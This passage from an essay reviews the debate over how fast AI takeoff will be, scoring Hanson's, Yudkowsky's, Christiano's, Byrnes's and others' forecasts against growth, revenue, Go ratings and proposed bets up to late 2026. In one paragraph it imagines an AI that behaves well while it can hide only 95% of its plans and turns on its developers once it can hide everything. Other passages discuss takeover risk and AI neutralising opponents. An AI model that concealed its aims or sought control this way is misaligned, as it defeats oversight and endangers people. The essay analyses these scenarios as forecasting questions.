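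This prediction is hard to score partly because a trained model is simple in design but enormously complicated in what it has learned. In 2011 Hanson told Yudkowsky that if the stuff that makes a mind powerful comes in a million little pieces, he would call it content. By that definition, the billions of numbers in a language model are content, and there is very little architecture. Yudkowsky can answer that what matters is how quickly a good architecture acquires content. In the same debate, he argued that human brains produce in hours what took evolution millions of years.

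Hanson's views held up best on the importance of human knowledge. He said in 2011 that machines were far behind people and would have to acquire what people know, because a machine in a basement that had to rediscover everything would stay behind. Developers solved this by training models on what people had written. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If a child takes in 100 million words by early adolescence, GPT-3 learned from roughly two thousand times as much language.

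Yudkowsky had written that a well-designed mind should do more than a human with less data. Such a mind may still be possible, but language models do not fit that description. He did expect AI to learn from "a huge pool of e-data" at a later stage, but in his scenario the AI could already understand the internet when it started reading it. Language models learned to understand text by training on it. Since 2024, developers have also relied heavily on training models by trial and error on mathematical and programming problems with checkable answers. This resembles how AlphaGo Zero learned and makes human text somewhat less central, though developers still train models on it first.

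Hanson was wrong about what form the knowledge would take. He thought AI that could use Cyc should be feasible well before AI that could use ordinary writing. He also said that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge. Instead, language models learned from ordinary writing and Cyc played no noticeable part, much as Yudkowsky would have expected.

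Hanson has been right so far about competition. Several companies sell models of similar ability, and the best downloadable models are only some months behind the best closed ones. In 2008 Hanson wrote that an industry of AI developers with real customers, common architectural standards and shared content might grow very quickly, but that it was hard to see how one project could pull far ahead.

Yudkowsky expected a large lead mainly because he thought AIs with different designs could not trade what they had learned. He pointed out that nobody writing an AI program in 2008 bought ready-made knowledge to put in it. Today developers routinely download and adapt trained models, and they can train one model on another's answers. Two models can learn from the same text even if they work quite differently inside. But the leading firms still train their main models from scratch, as Yudkowsky would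 have expected.

Yudkowsky's forecast concerns what happens once an AI can do AI research by itself, so close competition between AI companies today does not refute it. Public comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. If AI research ran ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's rate.

Yudkowsky came out ahead on breadth. He had compared an AI with human-like skill in only one field to a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. The same language model can draft a contract, translate a poem and write software, so these abilities arrived together. This is evidence against a world of narrow specialist AIs, although Yudkowsky had warned that he might be misdescribing Hanson's view. Language models' abilities are also very uneven. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson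 doubted that programmers could solve all the small, messy problems that insects solve, even if they tried. Language models have barely tested that claim, because few of those problems involve reading or writing.

Yudkowsky also listed things that he said should not happen. Developers have pushed language models past average human ability at many tasks without the models redesigning themselves, which is close to the path he had called unlikely and had agreed to count partly against himself. He ruled out altogether an AI that surpasses very smart people in general, still lacks insight into its own workings, and keeps improving smoothly without an explosion. Current systems are beginning to test that prediction, because AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, but they have not settled it.

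### How the two men keep score

Hanson has never ruled out a foom. In 2011 he told the Jane Street audience that "there is a chance he's right" about Yudkowsky, and that somebody should work on the problem. After AlphaGo Zero he wrote that neither view could be easily and clearly proven wrong. In the conversation with AI Impacts, he wanted people who expect AI soon to say whether they would still predict it judging only by how the field looks from outside.

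Yudkowsky thinks reality has turned out even further from Hanson's position than he had argued in their debate. He later described it as "way to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer". He was surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs before it starts to generalise, and by how fast such systems improve with more computing power. This fairly describes where Hanson went wrong, but it leaves out the human text and the close competition, which Hanson predicted better. One of Yudkowsky's own conclusions also weakens part of his original forecast. He wrote that if more computing power alone can take AI to human level and somewhat beyond, it becomes more plausible that AI will spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence.

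## Economic growth and the spread of AI as tests of slow takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on a measure for deciding which of them was right. In his 2018 essay, Christiano proposed using world output, the total value of goods and services the world produces. He predicted "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. If output doubles in one year without an earlier four-year doubling, takeoff is fast by his definition.

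### The four-year doubling

If output grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles after ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World output has been growing by about 3% a year, so a four-year doubling would require growth to rise more than sixfold. Christiano expected weaker AI systems to come first. He thought they might make the economy grow by 50% a year but not by 100%, and that the gap between those two milestones would probably be years, not months or decades. He chose output because he considered it a good indicator of other large effects of AI, including military advantages.

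A smooth acceleration can still fail this test. If annual growth goes from 3% to 4%, 11%, 33% and then 100%, output rises by only 58% in the four years before the year in which it doubles. If the growth rate instead doubles every year, from 6.25% to 12.5%, 25%, 50% and then 100%, output rises by a factor of 2.24 over the first four years, which passes the test. In effect, Christiano predicted that the growth rate will not rise much faster than by doubling each year.

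Christiano at first thought that a one-year doubling without an earlier four-year doubling would be more abrupt than anything in economic history, even allowing for the slower pace of the past. Kokotajlo checked this for AI Impacts by looking for periods in which world output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. He found two in the estimates of past output, both around the time farming began. A third candidate was the 300 years after 1300, but output had declined between 1100 and 1300, so part of that growth may have been a recovery. Christiano conceded that he had been wrong about the precedents, though he distrusted the data. The figures for early history are mostly population estimates combined with an assumption that output per person hardly changed.

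In the discussion that followed his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff by this definition at about 30%, and the chance of the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines at 10–20%. A one-year doubling with no warning would count against Christiano's argument, but he had never treated it as a remote possibility.

### Yudkowsky's case for ordinary growth until the end

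Discussing the criterion in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky was happy to argue that there will be no four-year doubling first, as long as an AI that consumes the solar system within days counts as doubling world output. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* similarly says that output works as a measure if someone can put a dollar value on whatever AIs build for themselves after wiping out humanity.

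Christiano's essay described fast takeoff as economic growth jumping from 3% to 3,000% a year. Yudkowsky objected that in his main scenario, growth stays at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies.

He reasoned that a lack of technology seldom limits economic growth. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and most of the remaining time is spent getting permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would save little time. Rich countries could greatly increase output by opening their borders and building more houses, but they forbid both, and he expected them to forbid AI from building houses too. Flawless machine translation would not remove the other barriers to trade and migration. He thought the company whose AI ends the world might well be able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology, but that the world would end a few years before regulators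 would have approved the car. On this view, an AI can't change the economy much until it is clever enough to get around institutions, and by then it is already dangerous.

Christiano answered that better AI could help people produce factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that all would. His case is strongest for computer chips and data centres, which firms can build in whichever country permits it, while Yudkowsky's is strongest for housing and medicine, which make up a large share of people's spending in rich countries.

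Christiano and Yudkowsky did find a milestone well short of the four-year doubling, which was 10% growth in world output in a single year. Christiano thought this was very likely to happen before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but he agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by widespread AI would sound much more like Christiano's view coming true. Such growth was still possible under his own model, because many shallow AI applications might add up to that much before anyone built the dangerous kind. No matching milestone could support Yudkowsky's view early. Ordinary growth fits both forecasts until very powerful AI arrives, and Yudkowsky expects people to have little time left by then to discuss the result.

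### Output as a late and unreliable indicator

Kokotajlo thinks economic output is the wrong thing to watch, even for someone who shares Christiano's picture of AI development. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. Better AI would cause both faster growth and loss of control, but the two would require different abilities and take different lengths of time. Companies must build products and sell them around the world to speed up growth, while an AI needs only to neutralise its opponents to take control. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control could well come years before growth accelerates, though it could also come years afterwards.

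Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on a single analogy. The example still weakens the claim that output is a good indicator of military advantage, because Europe's large advantage had already reshaped the world while growth looked normal.

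He also describes two scenarios in which the criterion gives what he considers the wrong answer. In one, companies need several years to deploy each new technology. Weaker AI systems are very profitable, research is visibly accelerating and everyone is alarmed, but most of the new machines reach the economy only when much stronger AI already exists. Growth then jumps from 3% to 300% with no period at 30%, so a takeoff that gave people years of warning counts as fast. In the other, a government takes over a country's computing centres and suddenly obtains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI gains control quickly but is too expensive to transform the economy at once. Output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so this sudden takeover counts as slow.

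Christiano was not persuaded. According to Kokotajlo, he replied that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier inventions did, so companies could deploy one generation widely in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his position much. Evidence from earlier technologies supports Kokotajlo on the length of the delay. Steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly reorganisation, and economists have found that such inventions can even reduce output at first. People can test Christiano's claim that AI will be different by measuring how long new models take to spread.

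Even with no delay, AI's effect may not be visible in total economic output until very late. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. To illustrate with invented numbers, the AI part might start at 0.1% of the economy and grow fivefold every year, while the rest grows by 3%.

| Year | AI part | Everything else | Total | Growth of total |
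|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 103 | 104 | 3% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 106 | 109 | 5% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 109 | 122 | 12% |
| 4 | 62.5 | 113 | 175 | 44% |
| 5 | 312.5 | 116 | 428 | 145% |

The AI part stays on its trend throughout, and anyone who had measured it separately could have forecast year 5 in year 1. Yet total output rises by only 75% in the four years before it more than doubles, so this counts as a fast takeoff under the criterion. Someone who looked only at total growth would have seen little unusual until year 3.

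The way statisticians measure output can also hide a large change. Suppose they compare the cost of a fixed basket of goods, and AI makes half of the basket, by value, ten times cheaper without affecting the other half. The basket now costs 55% of what it did, so the same income buys 1.8 times as many baskets. If that half became ten thousand times cheaper, the same income would still buy only about twice as many. The goods that AI cannot make cheaper limit the measured gain. Real statistics update the basket as spending changes, but the goods that remain expensive still account for much of the total.

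### Growth, productivity and revenue in 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the revised government estimate reported in Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The revision partly reflected business investment in AI. Growth from building data centres is not evidence that the AI inside them has made other work more productive. Output per hour worked is a better measure of that. It rose only 2.1% from a year earlier, at the low end of the range of annual increases over the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

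Revenue at AI companies has grown much faster than the economy. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), revenue grew by about 47% from the second quarter to the third, down from about 144% the quarter before. Even growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue by about 4.7 in a year (1.47⁴).

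At $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, less than a tenth of one percent of world output. That share is close to the starting point of the invented example, and the company's growth rate is close to the one used there. Few companies keep growing that fast for long, and revenue is an imperfect measure of what a company adds to output. Some of it replaces money that customers used to spend on other software or on staff, while some customers gain far more than they pay. But the comparison shows how ordinary economic growth in 2026 could be followed by a very large effect a few years later.

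Research inside AI companies can also speed up without visibly affecting national statistics. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that AI has already about doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.

Investment is somewhat better evidence. In 2021 Christiano estimated that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected this to grow to something like trillions before AI transformed the world, mostly in the hope of future profits. Yudkowsky said this picture sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he doubted that regulators would let AI earn enough to justify it. Anthropic alone has now disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. These will be spread over years and are not all for research, but spending is clearly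 moving in the direction Christiano expected.

Christiano also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year. His argument for smooth progress assumes that many well-funded competitors have already found the easy improvements, but if funding rose that suddenly, many of those improvements would still be unfound. Spending on AI has climbed steeply, but over several years. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive system could still be an odd prototype at the edge of a field that is spending trillions on something slightly different.

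Many people in the AI industry expect economic growth to accelerate soon, and *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists several of their forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10–15% a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. Moll and Imas, both economists, accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. At 4.5%, output would take almost 16 years to double.

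If they are right, Christiano's criterion may remain undecided until the 2040s, however capable AI becomes. They doubt explosive economic growth but not an explosion in AI capabilities, whereas sceptics of takeoff often doubt both. The table shows how three possible observations would bear on the main views.

| Observation | Christiano in 2018 | Yudkowsky | Explosion sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 3–5% and there is no superintelligence yet | Allowed for now | Allowed | Expected |
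| AI raises world growth above 10% before superintelligence | Expected | Unexpected, though not ruled out | Unexpected, at least soon |
| Superintelligence arrives while growth is still ordinary | Counts against him | Expected | Counts against them |

The first row describes the world in December 2026. Under all three views, those conditions were close to certain at this stage, so the growth figures have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should barely change anyone's mind about takeoff speed. They are evidence against the expectation that the language models of the early 2020s would transform the economy within a few years.

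### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

Christiano now considers it quite possible that what the third row describes will happen. He gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, which Patel's summary of their interview describes as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He said the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

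His reason was that AI companies are automating their own research, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of work that goes into AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, comments that apart from the timing, this is remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016. Christiano had always expected a feedback loop. In 2021 he imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again after three. But he expected the rest of the economy to change dramatically along the way, and a superintelligence in November 2027 would leave very little time for that.

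If output grows by 3% a year from late 2023 to late 2026, it will rise by about 9%. It would then have to grow by 83% in the final year to complete a four-year doubling by November 2027. So if superintelligence arrives by then, it will almost certainly arrive before the four-year doubling.

The criterion could still be met after superintelligence arrives, because it only compares two growth rates. A superintelligence might need several years to build factories, mines and power stations. Suppose growth were 3% in 2027, then 10%, 25% and 50% in the next three years, and 100% in 2031. Output would rise by a factor of 2.12 between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030, before the first one-year doubling in 2031. By Christiano's definition this would be a slow takeoff, even though his main reason for predicting one, that weaker AI would transform the world first, had turned out to be wrong.

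If annual economic growth rose from 3% to 100% within a year or two, the criterion for slow takeoff would not be met. It might also be impossible to check the criterion, because economic statistics might no longer be published if an AI had overthrown the world's governments.

Christiano discussed a similar case in 2021, when Yudkowsky asked what it would mean for the prediction if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 and not in 2055. Christiano replied that he would have been wrong if this meant a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, but not if it only meant that things felt crazy. He added that some of his important assumptions would have failed by then, so he would no longer have much confidence in the prediction. That answer concerned a different date and a more extreme outcome. His forecast of November 2026 is about what AI will be able to do and includes no figure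 for output, so we can't tell from it whether he still expects a four-year doubling to come first.

The forecast does not contradict his earlier probabilities either. Someone who gives fast takeoff a 30% chance can also give a one-in-three chance to superintelligence within a year, particularly if several years of building would follow in some of those cases. He has changed his estimate of how soon people may find out.

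### How quickly people and organisations adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor pay more attention to how people use AI than to total output. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, developing products, individuals deciding to use them, and organisations and laws adapting, which happens more slowly. AI companies can speed up the invention of methods without speeding up the other stages. The full benefits of switching factories from steam to electricity, for instance, took about forty years to appear because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

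The essay applies this distinction to a survey from August 2024, in which 40% of American adults said they used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Most of them used it only occasionally, and it assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours, so the 40% figure makes adoption look faster than it was. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between about 0.1 and 0.9 percentage points. An effect of that size could be hidden in the 2.1% productivity growth of 2026, so hours of use are a more sensitive test than national productivity.

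Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the people work in teams and use simple software. They also do not expect it to be much better at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that chance and human resistance limit how well anyone can do these things, however intelligent they are. A large and lasting lead for AI at either task would be evidence against their view. Researchers can test the forecasting prediction well with current systems, because they can put the same questions to people and to AI and score the answers within months. The persuasion prediction is harder to test, since no ethical experiment can try to talk people into seriously harming themselves.

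The essay also claims that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. A self-driving car has to gain much of its experience on real roads, where mistakes can cause serious harm, and its makers can extend its use only as fast as they can show it to be safe. Narayanan discussed this limit with Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Asterisk, 2025), including whether AI can transfer what it learns in games, mathematics and programming to messier work in the real world. If a system trained mostly on such tasks could quickly learn an unfamiliar job and do it reliably, developers could avoid much of the slow process that Narayanan describes. But AI will spread more gradually if every new job requires its own data, trials and corrections, even if it keeps improving at the tasks developers can simulate.

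This is a better test than another high score in programming or mathematics, where computers can check the answers. It can also provide relevant evidence sooner than growth figures can. To run it fairly, researchers would need to choose the jobs in advance, record how much special training each system received, and count the mistakes that people had to fix. Otherwise each side could cite only the results that support its view.

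Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo and other members of the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It shows that many observations cannot decide between the two groups' views. Both groups think that AI will remain a normal technology until strong artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at everything that matters). They agree that such an AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They expect AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon, but say it may still regularly fail at mundane tasks. They also agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet.

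So Kokotajlo doesn't have to revise his view if adoption is slow in 2026, and neither do Narayanan and Kapoor if benchmark scores are excellent. They still disagree about whether strong AI is likely to arrive soon and whether the outside world would slow it down once it did.

The joint statement also says that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. National statistics would be of little use, because if a company automated its research without releasing the resulting models, neither output nor adoption would change until the explosion was well under way. Governments would have to monitor the research itself.

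## The 2021 search for a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Because growth figures will settle little until very late, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky looked for events they could check sooner in a September 2021 discussion. Cotra tried to turn the two men's differences into bets. They discussed chess and Go programs, financial markets, language models and the value of early AI products. The search led to a single bet, on how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

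### Chess and Go

Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been, and asked him whether the arrival of neural networks would stand out on a graph of chess engines' strength over time. Yudkowsky expected a small jump for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, then a levelling off, then another jump for DeepMind's programs. But he said he had no strong opinion about chess and could not remember anyone being surprised by its trend. Christiano then found a list of engine ratings by year, but he thought its last entry was an early engine with a neural network, so he couldn't tell how large the effect was either. The graph could have been a small but fair test, but neither man had predicted a specific number.

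Christiano and Yudkowsky found more to discuss in the history of computer Go. By Christiano's account, Go programs improved by about one stone, or roughly one amateur grade, each year from 1980 to 2015. They had reached a strong amateur level by 2012. About four years later, the first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better, which was close to the trend. AlphaGo Zero then gained about eight more stones, and Christiano at first put it five or six years ahead of the trend.

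He then redid the calculation in Elo points, a rating system in which a player who is 200 points ahead should score about 76%. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of five years earlier. Its lead over the trend was therefore

3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years.

Some of this came from better hardware, and games between versions of one program exaggerate rating differences. Christiano settled on about ten years, which he agreed was a lot more than five.

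Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit with hindsight, to make the progress look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points. Yudkowsky was wrong about the graph, but the Elo calculation nearly doubled Christiano's estimate of the jump.

Christiano had now conceded a ten-year discontinuity in Go, but he denied that it was much evidence about takeoff. He argued that a rich newcomer could leap ahead because hardly anyone had invested in Go. He accepted that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI improving AI were like AlphaZero, but he thought such leaps became much rarer as a technology became important and attracted more effort. This explanation fits his 2018 essay, although nobody had used it to forecast the size of the Go jump. It annoyed him that Yudkowsky kept saying AlphaGo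 should have surprised him. According to one reader's summary of his position, Yudkowsky should either stop counting AlphaGo as a success or offer bets on similar future events.

### Markets, language models and early products

Yudkowsky also argued from share prices. He had read about the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, weeks before markets fell sharply. He asked why foresighted AI companies should make the benefits of AI arrive early and smoothly if thousands of professional investors react late. Christiano pointed out that the market had fallen only 1.5% in the latest drop, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that moves of that size were mostly noise and said he had meant the larger swings around Evergrande itself.

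When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the discussion, Cotra suggested plotting how each of a set of performance measures improves as language models get bigger, and betting on how many of these trends would break upward within two or three years. Yudkowsky doubted that they could agree on what counted as a break. He also expected them to argue over whose view a given trend supported. If AI was taking less and less time to go from matching people at a task to far surpassing them, for example, Yudkowsky would see this as a sign of fast takeoff, but Christiano could extrapolate it like any other trend, so both would bet on the same outcome.

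Cotra narrowed the proposal by suggesting that Yudkowsky bet against Christiano's confidence that the trends could predict how well a model ten times bigger would perform. For example, people might not find GPT-4 more coherent than GPT-3, or a new idea might greatly reduce the computing power needed. Yudkowsky doubted that they could agree on terms. He also thought that a trend measured by a benchmark would probably hold for at least one more step, partly because developers aim for good scores.

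People readily noticed the improvement when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI reported that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. Christiano would probably have won this bet, but the win would have been little evidence about takeoff, because Yudkowsky had not expected the trends to fail.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closer to a real disagreement about the value of AI products. Yudkowsky said GPT-3 had very few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". He compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations but is worth almost nothing. Christiano agreed that GPT-3 was of little use, but thought this was mainly because it was still "really dumb". Yudkowsky's explanation implies that most of the value should appear late, when a system can do a whole job, while Christiano's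 implies that each more intelligent model should be worth more than the last.

They could have turned this into a bet on the revenue of language model companies, but did not. Anthropic's revenue has since grown to $17 billion a quarter, although its models still make mistakes. A programmer can test code and a lawyer can check a draft, so a tool that does most of a job is often worth paying for. This favours Christiano's explanation but does not refute Yudkowsky, who had said his view allowed earlier technologies to have some impact and some company to make a profit.

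### Why early evidence fits both views

Cotra traced the disagreement to what each man regarded as AI's equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight. Christiano thought it had already happened, possibly with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom. He thought AI was now in a long period of investment and improvement like the one that followed the first flight in aviation. Yudkowsky thought AI's first flight was still to come. He saw the existing AI industry as predating it, so he had no particular reason to expect a break in the industry's trends.

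A smooth trend would then be only weak evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chance that a benchmark trend breaks sharply upward within three years is 10% if Yudkowsky is right and 5% if Christiano is right. If no break occurs, the likelihood ratio for Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. The trend would have to hold for 13 such periods, almost 40 years, to halve the odds on Yudkowsky's view. Tracking more benchmarks would help only slightly, because the same models are scored on all of them.

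Some abilities might also improve smoothly without any visible effect. In their first exchange on the subject, Yudkowsky and Christiano considered an AI that wants to act against its developers. Yudkowsky argued that if it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, it will do nothing suspicious, to avoid getting caught. Once it can hide everything, it can act. Its ability to deceive may have grown gradually, perhaps over a couple of hours, while its behaviour changed all at once. Developers who had seen only good behaviour until then could not have told this AI from a harmless one.

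Yudkowsky also warned readers not to treat any one of his scenarios as essential to his view. He used them to show that a precursor can contain nearly all of a technology without having nearly all of its effect, and one possible counterexample is enough to show that. But if no particular scenario has to come true, people have few details to check as AI develops.

### Does the fast view risk too little?

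Christiano complained that Yudkowsky predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand". He was happy to accept that AI might differ from all earlier technologies, but he wanted Yudkowsky to name a difference that people could observe before the end. Yudkowsky thought this was like asking about humanity's effect on the climate at the time of *Homo erectus*. He claimed to know that ability takes off somewhere above that level.

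He also made the same complaint in return, asking for a concrete, bold prediction about the next few years that an ordinary good forecaster would not make. Christiano had offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose, but Yudkowsky replied that a bet requires a disagreement. He said that both men thought their own view was the normal one and followed from the world as it was, so each was disappointed when he asked the other for a surprising prediction.

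Yudkowsky also objected to Christiano's premise that weaker versions come first. He said that however sudden a takeoff was, someone could look back and find earlier systems that seemed to lead up to it. So the premise is nearly impossible to refute unless it specifies how much effect the weaker systems will have, and how long before the takeoff.

Christiano had specified this with his four-year doubling of world output, which is a bold prediction. Yudkowsky had also named observations that would count against his view. He had said that 10% growth from widespread AI would look like Christiano's view coming true, and that investment in the trillions before AI transforms the world sounded almost prohibited on his own view. The fast view is therefore falsifiable, but it can be fairly criticized because nearly all the evidence that could strongly support it would arrive too late to be useful,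 while most earlier evidence is merely compatible with it.

Such evidence can still count against a view if the rival view made it more likely. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated how far the huge investment in AI should shift someone between the two views. He wrote that a gradual takeoff implied that investment on this scale would come first, while the older picture of a small team leaping to superintelligence implied almost nothing about it. He put the likelihood ratio at about 2 to 1 in favour of slower takeoff. At that ratio, someone who had given the two views equal odds would now give the fast one 33%, while someone who had been 90% confident in it would still be 82% confident.

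In the 2021 discussion, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned whether the history of technology was relevant. He said there might be an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as people without enormous computing power. He argued that whether it exists is a fact about the world, and he did not see what the history of bridges and ships could reveal about it. Carl Shulman, a researcher, replied that this history, which includes computer science, shows how rarely one idea brings an enormous gain in a field where thousands of people are working. He added that AI that improves both its software and its hardware could already produce extreme acceleration, and that a huge leap from one new algorithm at the same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle".

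### Byrnes's brain-like AI

Byrnes gives the most explicit reason why early evidence might be missing. He expects superintelligence to come from a learning method like that of the human cortex, and thinks language models will never reach it. He guesses that the new method could train a human-level AI on about one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. Its inventors would not need large investors or early customers. They would also have little reason to work on a product when they could spend that time making the AI much better. So he expects hardly any sales, publicity or economic effects beforehand.

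He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make someone very rich, but says they do happen, and gives Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases as examples. In 2025 he also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite the prospect of fame and a million-dollar prize. He argued that a proof might still turn out to be short and elegant.

Greenblatt's main objection applied Christiano's argument to the new method. He argued that people will find a worse version first, run it on enormous computers and combine it with language models. He expects someone with a very large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also argued that a simple core need not mean rapid progress, since modern language models took many years to develop even though a 30-page guide could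 explain their core. He gave only about a 3% chance that a small team with few chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, ahead of better-funded groups.

Byrnes had cited AlphaZero, which took a long time to reach the level of a skilled human and then needed little extra work to become far better. Greenblatt estimated that this improvement took 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He also noted that chess and Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range.

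Another commenter argued that evolution keeps a change only if it is immediately useful, so the brain's method must consist of parts, perhaps twenty, that were each useful on their own. Researchers might need years to find them all, the commenter said. Byrnes replied that his claim about speed covers only the period from the first impressive result that language models can't match to superintelligence, not the earlier work. Systems with half the parts may exist for years, but he expects them to remain obscure because language models do the same things better.

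This reply makes his forecast coherent, but it also means that most evidence can't count against it. Success by language models could still refute his other claim, that they will fall short, and in 2025 he expected people to find out "quite soon". If language models reached superintelligence first, his new method would no longer matter much for takeoff. In the February 2026 *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he and the host discussed whether language models could do several specific things.

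| Test for language models | What Byrnes expects | Can people run it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Use a complicated programming language that he spent a year inventing and never published | Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code would do worse than he would, though he isn't certain | Yes |
| Learn to control an oddly shaped robot with a joystick in a month, without trial-and-error training of the model | They would be pretty bad at it | Yes |
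| Take over 80% of today's salaried jobs within a few years | He would bet against it, without great confidence | Only by waiting |
| Invent science and technology from nothing over thousands of years in a sealed virtual world | They would fail | No |

The first test would give Byrnes a year's head start. Researchers could make it fair by giving the same manual to an AI and to programmers who had never seen the language. Byrnes would not name a level of unemployment that would change his mind. He also withdrew his earlier prediction that language models would "plateau", because they might keep improving in some ways, as chess engines do, without ever matching people in others. The new wording is more precise, but continued improvement in the models would no longer be enough to prove him wrong.

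Byrnes had not changed his view by the middle of the year. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), he argued that language models owe most of their ability to imitating human text, and much less to reinforcement learning, in which they try things and are rewarded for success. In one illustration, an untrained network has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of doing some task. Imitation raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Counted in doublings, imitation contributes about 322 and reinforcement learning about 10. Byrnes agrees that the last ten can still decide whether a product is useful. One reader objected that goals and general reasoning skills may take up very little information yet matter far more than everything else.

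If Byrnes is right, language models should do best where people have left plenty of examples. He could not recall a language model that had mastered a field far from anything people had thought about by learning from automatic checking alone. AlphaGo Zero did something like this in Go, and a similar success by a language model would be strong evidence against his view.

He also compared understanding recent AI proofs with a teenager learning the most advanced number theory. The teenager needs years to absorb the new concepts, while mathematicians could understand the AI results Byrnes had looked at fairly quickly, using concepts they already had. Mathematicians can check whether this is also true of later AI proofs. A proof that rested on a large body of new theory built by the AI would count against his view much more than a clever combination of known ideas.

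Byrnes told one reader that he found it "tricky" to turn the limit he has in mind into concrete predictions. He was confident that language models could not wipe out humanity, develop science centuries beyond ours and colonise the galaxy, but less sure that they could not do the first alone. Christiano's complaint about Yudkowsky also applies to Byrnes, because people could check the predictions he is surest of only after a catastrophe.

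### A formal search for cruxes

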